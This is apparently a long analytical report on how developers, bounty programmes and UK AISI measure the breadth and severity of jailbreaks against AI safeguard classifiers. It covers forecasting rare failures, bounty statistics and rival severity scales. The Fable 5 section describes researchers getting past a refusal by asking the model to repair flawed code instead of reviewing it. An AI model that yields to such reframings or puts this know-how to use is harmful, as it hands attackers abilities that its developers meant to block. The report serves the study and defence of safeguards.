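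Related formulas make predictions for more than one further attempt. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses one to predict how many new items of knowledge a language model would produce if researchers kept asking. A red team could use it to predict new types of failure, under similar assumptions. Even a good prediction would not show how broad those failures were. For example, the 1.2% could include a 0.01% chance of finding a universal attack.

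### Forecasting rare failures

A tester can measure how close each prompt came to working instead of counting types. This is useful because, as Kaur showed, clean tests provide very little information about rare failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured what they call the elicitation probability *p* of each prompt, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. A prompt that the model almost always refuses may still have a probability of one in a million. The forecast depends on the most dangerous prompts in the test. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

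*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

If *ψ* is the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, they expect a straight line for large *n*:

log(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

The method fits a line with parameters *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extends the line to estimate the worst prompt's score in a much larger set.

To check this, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast results for much larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores.

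| Quantity forecast | Error of Jones and colleagues' method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. This rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. In a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a key word. The average error in that test was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5.

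Even if each prompt has only a small chance of producing a harmful reply, at least one such reply can be likely across many prompts, just as it can be over repeated tries of one request. A developer who looked only for reliable jailbreaks would miss this risk.

The method assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, and their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test, while deployed models answer billions. If a model has a planted trigger, a string that makes it comply every time, the results from ordinary prompts could still form a perfectly straight line and give no sign of the trigger. A test that contains only prompts that read like normal English would likewise give no sign of a gibberish suffix that works as an attack.

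The forecasts don't measure breadth either. Each concerns one behaviour, such as giving instructions for one substance, so a high forecast could come from a narrow attack or a universal one. A tester could try to extrapolate in the same way from the breadths of randomly chosen attacks instead of from prompt probabilities, but Jones and colleagues did not test this.

### What a report on breadth would need

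To show whether a model has universal failures, a report would need three results for each domain of harm:

- **The distribution of breadth.** The tester measures the breadth *b*(*a*) of each attack *a* and reports how many attacks fall into each range, such as 0–10% or 75–100%.
- **The maximum.** This is the highest *b*(*a*) that the tester found.
- **The cost of reaching a stated breadth.** One simple version divides the total cost of the search by the number of attacks that reached, for example, 75%.

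The maximum breadth needs a second test, because the top score among many attacks is partly due to luck. Suppose 1,000 attacks each work on half of all requests, and the tester tries each on 20 random requests. If the results are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one attack succeeds on 17 or more and appears to have a breadth of at least 85%. Running the top few attacks on new requests would correct this with few extra tests.

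The cost figure has to account for overlap between attacks, as FAR.AI's estimate does. If testers spend $5,000 and find four attacks above 75%, all rewordings of one template, the cost per discovery is closer to $5,000 than to $1,250. Testers who find none should still report what they spent and how they chose their attacks.

A report can number the attacks and give the breadth of each without printing any of them. This addresses the possible objection from developers that publishing results for each attack would help attackers.

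Some published evaluations already report parts of this. Ben-Tov and colleagues come closest to reporting the distribution, because they measured the breadth of every suffix, though only for a small open model without safeguard classifiers. The Best-of-N study gives the maximum breadth of its random changes and of its prefixes on a commercial model. FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closest to reporting cost, but its filter drops weak attacks early, so their breadth is known only roughly.

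## How developers and governments test for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government test directly for universal jailbreaks, at least for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for hacking. This is the main evidence against the claim that red teaming neglects universal failures. An attack that works on only one request counts for little in these tests, so a developer can't confuse many narrow failures with one broad one.

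### The first Constitutional Classifiers bounty

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues published the results of a bounty on Anthropic's first safeguard classifiers. Anthropic had invited 405 people to attack a Claude model protected by an input classifier and an output classifier. Participants had to get the model to answer ten CBRN questions and could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many it answered. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours attacking the model, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

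Participants extracted some harmful information, but none got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None got answers to more than six with about as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

One report did appear to succeed, but the researchers found that a software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. They didn't count this as a universal jailbreak because the classifier had worked. However, a product with the same error would have had a universal failure, and it wouldn't matter to a real attacker which component was at fault.

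The bounty's success rule was stricter than the researchers' definition, which requires a universal jailbreak to work on "the vast majority" of questions in a domain. An attack that works on 90% of CBRN questions would work on all of ten randomly chosen ones only 35% of the time. The bounty could therefore have missed an attack that met the definition, although participants knew the questions and could tailor their attacks to them.

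The classifiers in the bounty also blocked too many harmless requests for Anthropic to use them in a product. Sharma and colleagues trained a more lenient set to block information about chemical weapons. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. They tested this set mainly with an automated evaluation, in which the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. These averages don't show whether any one attack was a universal jailbreak, which is what the bounty had tested for in the stricter classifiers.

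In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration of its classifiers to the public, and this did produce a universal jailbreak.

### Four designs compared

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar bounties on four later systems, with eight questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The earliest had separate input and output classifiers, like the system in the 2025 bounty. The other three judged each reply together with its prompt. The newest used a *probe*, a classifier that reads the guarded model's activations and needs very little compute, and ran a larger classifier only when the probe flagged the exchange.

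High-risk attacks are those that got answers to at least six of the eight questions. The last column of this table gives a 95% confidence interval for their rate, calculated from the counts.

| System | Prompts sent | High-risk attacks | Of these, answered all eight | High-risk attacks per million prompts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
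| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | None reported | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | None reported | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If a campaign should produce *λ* successful attacks on average, the chance that it produces exactly *k* is:

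P(*k*) = *λ*<sup>*k*</sup>e<sup>−*λ*</sup> ÷ *k*!

For the exchange classifier, *k* is 2. An average of 7.2 would give a count of 2 or lower only 2.5% of the time, and an average of 0.24 would give a count of 2 or higher 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval for the average runs from 0.24 to 7.2, or 1.1 to 32 attacks per million prompts.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the exchange classifier is substantially more robust than the separate classifiers because its rate of high-risk attacks was less than half as high. Two events are too few to establish this. If both systems were equally weak, 15 attacks would split at least this favourably for the exchange classifier about 25% of the time. The difference is even smaller for attacks that got answers to all eight questions, at 5.8 per million prompts for the separate classifiers and 4.4 for the exchange classifier.

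The evidence of improvement is stronger when the three newer designs are pooled. Together they had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 prompts, and if they were no better than the old design, a result at least this favourable would occur only 4% to 5% of the time. Judging the reply together with the prompt probably helps, but the counts are too small to rank the three newer designs.

Even these calculations are optimistic, because they treat successful attacks as independent and assume that the campaigns differed only in the classifiers. But one participant who finds a weakness may report several attacks that exploit it. For the two newest systems, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones for practice, and paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. Lower pay for partial attacks could reduce the number of attacks that succeed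 on six or seven questions, even if the classifiers were no stronger.

The comparison also depends on the unit. The researchers mainly report attacks per prompt because some systems received far more testing than others. But one person may plan for hours before sending a single prompt, while another sends hundreds of small variations. Participants in the last campaign averaged about 114 prompts per hour.

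Newer systems did not consistently take longer to break. Participants reported an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks of the separate classifiers, and 100 hours to find the one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier. High-risk attacks on the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours, and the only high-risk attack on the newest system took 30.

The newest system closes the gap in the 2025 study between the version tested and the version in use, because people searched for universal jailbreaks in a system that was practical to deploy. It takes about 3.5% as much compute to run as the separate classifiers, and it flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a month-long trial.

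### The cost of getting past a classifier

A universal jailbreak may get past the safeguards but leave the attacker with a much less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a hard multiple-choice science test under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the reply. The model scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing.

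A breadth score alone wouldn't detect this loss. The bounty rubrics detect some of it, but a reply can contain many of the expected details and still ruin the procedure with a mistake a non-expert wouldn't notice.

The large difference between the two attacks is also a reason for concern, because Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can probably develop others that do less damage to the model's abilities.

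### What the bounty hunters missed

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty hunters had sent the same system 569,000 prompts without finding an attack that made it answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's.

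A bounty in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. It is better evidence about how much effort finding one takes, because it shows that a particular group of people, with particular tools and rewards, did not find one in the time they spent. A group with better tools may find one much faster. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that by February 2026, automated search had also produced universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems.

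Real attackers face some obstacles that bounty hunters don't. Anthropic gave its participants access to the model so that they could attack it, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help. An attacker who needs tens of thousands of prompts to develop a jailbreak might therefore need many accounts, though someone with a copy of a finished jailbreak wouldn't.

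### Expert time as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures the effort an attack takes by recording how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Narrow successes don't count, so the timing ends only when an attack reliably draws out forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

| Comparison | Less protected | More protected |
|---|---|---|
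| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other harms and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

The top row comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, and the other two come from Davies's talk. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and its tests covered models released up to October 2025.

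In the earlier formula for an attacker's effort, *F* + *ck*, expert time estimates *F*, the effort of finding an attack. Repeated tries and narrow successes inflate an attack success rate but not expert time, which is also easy to understand. Its main weakness is that each figure may come from a single search by one team.

Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak in every hour of work. A single search that took seven hours would then be consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. The difference between the two systems in the top row is still unlikely to be pure luck. If both were equally hard to jailbreak, a ratio of at least 42 between the two search times, in the observed direction, would occur only about 2% of the time.

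The ten-minute attack used a publicly known vulnerability, while the seven-hour one required a new universal jailbreak. A developer could produce part of the increase in time just by blocking the known attack. The rest depends on how many new attacks remain and how hard they are to find, which a single search can't measure.

Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks. If the team's attacks improved during the six months between the two systems, the comparison understates how much the safeguards improved. Retesting the older system with the new methods would separate the two effects. Davies calls the time needed "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

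Seven hours is not much time for a group prepared to spend months on a weapon, but UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. The value of the added hours therefore depends on whether the people a developer is worried about can find a jailbreak themselves, hire someone who can, or obtain one that someone else has found.

UK AISI attributes the gains mainly to work on safeguards rather than to smarter models. In data from the Gray Swan agent contest, differences in the models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. That comparison used average success rates for a selected set of attacks, so it doesn't directly measure resistance to universal jailbreaks. But it fits the finding that the time experts need to jailbreak a single model varies widely by type of request, even though the model's intelligence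 stays the same.

### What developers report

Developers publish *system cards*, documents that describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra covers universal jailbreaks at length. OpenAI says that some probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

OpenAI tested its biological and hacking safeguards against known jailbreaks and systematic variations of them, and used automated attackers to search for new ones. In much of this testing, the attackers had information the public doesn't have, including the model's written reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. An attacker with this information can see why an attempt failed and adjust the next one.

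One part of the automated testing used the equivalent of 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. This counts only the computing used by the target model, not the attacking models. Known jailbreaks for hacking and variations on them produced no successful attacks on a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. But the search for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

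Four private red-teaming companies also tested the safeguards and could see which stage blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to obtain help that OpenAI's policies forbid while preserving the model's ability to do the task. A simple count of forbidden replies would also include attacks that get past the safeguards but make the model useless.

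These results are hard to turn into an estimate of risk. The card doesn't report how many different attacks the automated search tried, how many worked or what share of requests each successful attack unlocked. Computing time, like expert time, measures effort, but an efficient search can do more in 1,000 hours than a poor one in 200,000. OpenAI says its attackers have become more efficient, which makes comparisons with earlier models harder.

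OpenAI has found universal jailbreaks in its own testing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it improved its safeguards' coverage of universal jailbreaks that intensive automated red teaming had found. In its public biology bounties, it asks participants for a single universal jailbreak. OpenAI has also worked with UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to red-team its safeguards against biological misuse.

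In its recent cards, Anthropic focuses more on how serious a jailbreak is. When a safeguard classifier on Fable 5 detects a hacking request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so an attacker must get past the classifier to benefit from Fable 5's greater hacking ability. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic describes breaking the hacking safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which leaves open whether testers found less severe ones.

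Anthropic has also published a draft framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks. A shared standard would help because developers and attackers can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. For example, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic rejected a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch.

Independent tests can apply the same rule to models from different companies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had universal jailbreaks that were cheap to find.

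### Eight questions for a whole domain

The direct tests address much of the criticism that red teaming can't tell narrow failures from broad ones, but they measure breadth on very few questions. Eight questions across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is an average of two per type, and someone trying to build any one of these weapons would have many more.

If the bounty's eight questions were a random sample of questions in the domain and an attack worked on all eight, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the attack works on at least 69% of questions in the domain. If it worked on all 72 questions in a larger sample, the lower limit would be about 96%. The real uncertainty is greater because participants designed their attacks for the bounty's questions.

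A developer could reduce this uncertainty by trying each successful attack on questions the participants had never seen. The four campaigns run by Cunningham and colleagues produced 21 high-risk attacks. Testing each attack on 100 new questions would take 2,100 prompts if each question needed only one, while participants sent about 1.7 million. A person would have to adapt some attacks to each question, but that effort is worth measuring because a user of the jailbreak would have to make it too.

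Hidden questions would also help to measure near misses. An attack that gets the model to answer five of the eight questions doesn't count as a high-risk vulnerability, even though it may work on more than half of the domain. With more questions, a developer could tell whether the attack works broadly and failed on the other three by chance, or works narrowly and happened to suit those five.

These tests also start from requests that the safeguards are supposed to block, but some harmful requests may need no jailbreak. OpenAI's card reports that SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards a set of requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The model refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the answers it did give may have been fairly harmless, since SecureBio's earlier assessment noted that answers to such requests vary in risk.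 But UK AISI also found that some models directly answered certain malicious requests, even in categories with safeguards. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks would give participants little reason to report requests that work without one.

### Harms without a universal test

OpenAI's card reports searching for universal jailbreaks only in biological misuse and hacking. For violence, it gives the share of stored jailbreak prompts that the model refused (98.3% in the most severe category). Readers can't tell from that share whether any one method works on most violent requests. For other harms, such as extremism and self-harm, the card mainly reports how often the model responded safely in difficult conversations.

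Developers have reason to concentrate on a few domains, such as biological and chemical weapons, where an attack could kill many people and planning one would likely require many answers from the model. UK AISI adds that a domain with few harmless uses may be easier to protect without hindering ordinary users. A strict classifier for fraud, by contrast, might block people trying to write a normal sales email or learn how scams work.

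The argument for measuring breadth applies to crimes that each need only one answer, as well as to long weapons projects. If thousands of people use the same universal jailbreak to write different fraudulent messages, the total damage depends on how reliably it works across their requests.

In these less protected domains, universal jailbreaks can be found quickly. Davies's team needed only about ten minutes on one model. But most published tests don't regularly measure breadth in each domain, so outsiders can't tell whether protection is improving. At ten minutes per domain, an expert could look for universal jailbreaks in 20 domains in an afternoon.

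## When a narrow failure is enough

A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks makes sense if narrow ones do little harm. The main reason to think they do little harm is Sharma and colleagues' argument that a novice building a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions. The argument is convincing when the attacker is a novice of this kind, but other attackers may need much less help.

### Why long projects favour broad attacks

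Suppose a project requires answers to *n* questions, and an attack works on a share *b* of all questions in the field. If the project's questions are a random sample and each success is independent, the chance that the attack works on all *n* is *b*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Breadth of the attack | 1 answer needed | 5 answers needed | 20 answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
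| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An attack with a breadth of 99% is hardly better than one with 90% when a single answer is enough, but it is nearly seven times as likely to get every answer for a project that needs 20.

Wrong answers add up in the same way. If 95% of the model's answers are correct, a set of 20 answers is entirely correct only 36% of the time, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong.

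The calculation assumes that the attacker needs all 20 answers from the model. Breadth matters less when some of them are available elsewhere. If 15 are in a textbook, an attack with a breadth of 90% has a 59% chance of covering the other five.

### Attackers who need less

An expert who already knows 19 of the 20 steps needs only the missing one. An attack that works on 1% of questions is as useful to that expert as a universal one if the 1% includes the missing step, and the expert can search for an attack on exactly that request. But there are far fewer experts than novices, and experts have other ways to learn, so a narrow jailbreak helps them only if the model can provide information they can't easily find elsewhere.

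An AI agent can do harm with a single action, as in the Gray Swan contests. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious on a model that can change a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot. An agent can also carry out a long project from one instruction, so the attacker no longer has to ask 20 questions. But safeguards can check every step the agent takes, and an attack that gets past them once may fail later. For example, CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that UK AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, but extending it to long agentic tasks took days.

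An attacker with 20 questions can also get every answer that a universal jailbreak would provide by finding a separate narrow attack for each question. The main obstacle is that each search produces failed attempts, which the developer may notice. Suppose each attack takes 100 failures to find, and each failure carries a 0.1% chance that the developer bans the account. The attacker would find one attack without a ban 90% of the time, but all 20 only 14% of the time. Bans are less effective if attackers use many accounts or share the attacks they find.

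Finally, some harms require only one reply from a model. The reply might be a fraudulent email or, more seriously, a description of a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. An attacker may be able to use that description against thousands of systems.

The premise that universal failures carry more risk than narrow ones is therefore strongest for weapons projects by novices and weaker for hacking. A dispute over a hacking safeguard in June 2026 showed that a lot can depend on whether people consider a jailbreak narrow.

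### The Fable 5 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguard classifiers.

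Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had bypassed those safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its reason for testing the model is unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

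Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without further details.

That afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (NewsTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Nolan writes that the US government had never used export controls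 to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, gives the most detailed public account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

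Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on June 12, called this a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company argued that such a finding shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new model releases. It said testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

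How narrow the technique was depends on whether we count types of hacking or target programs. It did not unlock ransomware, phishing or most other kinds of hacking. But it might have worked on a very large number of programs, because a developer can ask for repairs to any piece of code.

Anthropic also argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its June 30 account, it reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. By then Anthropic had stopped calling the finding narrow and classed it as "minor", its term for a jailbreak that reaches only material the classifiers block as a precaution.

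### The government's case

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the administration had found a jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls after he refused. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official similarly accused the company of "recklessness". According to the same report, the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, which would make the finding far more serious than Anthropic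 described. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

One official also told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same threat as this one, because none had reached the level of Mythos. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration was concerned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

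In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He testified that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for such assessments. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

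The administration's position doesn't depend on the report's examples being dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who sided with Anthropic on the facts, gives a version of the argument in *The Once and Future Fable 3*: if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, what matters is that it got out. Amazon's researchers had used code with known or planted flaws that weaker models could also find, so the examples couldn't show whether the technique would also unlock abilities that only Fable 5 had.

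Mowshowitz thinks an experiment could have settled this. A tester would take real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who didn't know where the flaw was would then try to exploit it, some using Fable 5 with the reported technique and others using the weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the technique would have added nothing. Anthropic compared the models only on the flaws in the report, which is a narrower test.

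Little public evidence supports another suspicion, that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Nolan notes that Semafor, which reported the suspicion, could not establish what evidence the government had. Mowshowitz cites a later report in The Verge that traced the suspicion to confusion with an earlier incident.

### What outside experts thought

Moussouris considers the reported behaviour ordinary defensive work. She argues that defenders need a model that can repair code, explain why the repair matters and test that it works, so any attempt to remove the ability would make the model worse for them. She sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, but Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

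More than 100 security leaders and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports their view that models like Mythos are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris says the colleagues who signed had not yet read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about what other models could do than about the bypass.

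Some commentators were less forgiving of Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security writer Schneier (2026) noted how quickly someone had got past the restriction on cyberattacks. Mowshowitz believed no real jailbreak had occurred, but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 offline when asked. He wanted companies to be in the habit of withdrawing a model first and arguing afterwards, because a future request might have better grounds.

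Amazon's stated priority was close to Anthropic's. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says the most important purpose of such guardrails is to keep "deep vulnerability research" away from adversaries. By that standard, too, the main issue was whether the bypass gave access to abilities beyond those of ordinary models.

### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had considered "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, but reserved the right to change the terms. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

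Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique, one way of asking for help with code, more than 99% of the time. The company says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which partly confirms Moussouris's warning.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

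During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only hacking and scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do the same | Expert-level help with severe consequences if misused |
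| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or the finder keeps it confidential | Already public |

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so the scores behave roughly like logarithms. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities:

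log(*g*) + log(*t*) + log(*p*) = log(*g* × *t* × *p*)

A reasonable estimate of the total expected harm from a jailbreak is *g* × *t* × *p*, where *g* is the extra harm it makes possible per task, *t* is the number of tasks, and *p* is the chance that an attacker obtains and uses it.

Anthropic adds scores rather than multiplying them, so a zero on one doesn't make the total zero. It therefore has a separate rule for capability gain. If that score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad it is. For example, a prompt that got a model to repeat any published hacking tutorial would be universal over a huge set of requests but still be rated CJS-0.

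Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before other tools could find it would have been serious. A jailbreak that revealed it today would score zero because every security scanner detects it.

A breadth score of zero, by contrast, doesn't stop the scoring. The calculated level is also only a minimum, and reviewers can raise it if a single output is severe enough, such as one that reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable. They can also raise it if a jailbreak is hard to fix or becomes much more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks. These rules address two of the objections to the many-step argument, namely that a single reply can cause harm and that narrow attacks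 can be combined.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the draft's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many hacking tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so that finding would also be rated CJS-0, the lowest rating on the scale Anthropic proposed, even though it had taken Anthropic's product offline. The rule is still defensible, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools does little harm. But the rating depends on whether reviewers score what the technique has produced so far or what it could produce. Scoring only past outputs would reward a developer for shutting down an investigation early.

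### Criticism and rival scales

Resilient Cyber compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Many organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores left out whether anyone was exploiting a flaw and whether an attacker could reach it. A recent US government directive replaced the CVSS-based rules for federal agencies with a method that gives more weight to circumstances. Resilient Cyber expects the jailbreak scale to need similar additions, such as what data the model can reach and what it can do without approval. It also thinks an independent body should maintain the scale, rather than the companies whose models are graded.

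CNAS had proposed four axes of its own on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. One of them, depth, distinguishes jailbreaks that work in a single exchange from those that last through a long agentic task.

The bounty programme 0DIN scores jailbreaks in a different way. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* uses this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

*V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* is the share of tested models it affects, *R* is the share of subjects it works on, and *F* is the average quality of the answers. Each is between 0 and 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces answers of 80% quality scores 6.95.

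A narrow attack can outrank a universal one because transfer between vendors and models accounts for 40% of the score, more than the range of subjects does. When 0DIN tests 31 models from 5 vendors, a jailbreak that produces perfect answers on every subject but works on only one model scores about 6.5. A jailbreak that works on only one subject has *R* set to 0 if nobody can adapt it to others, but it still scores 7.0 if it produces perfect answers on all 31 models.

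| Property of the jailbreak | Anthropic | *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on many kinds of request | Breadth | 30% of the score | Universality |
| Works on many models | Not an axis | 40% of the score | Not an axis |
| Goes beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Not scored | Part of "unlocks" |
| Is easy to obtain | Discoverability | Not scored | Diffusion |
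| Lasts through long tasks | Not an axis | Not scored | Depth |

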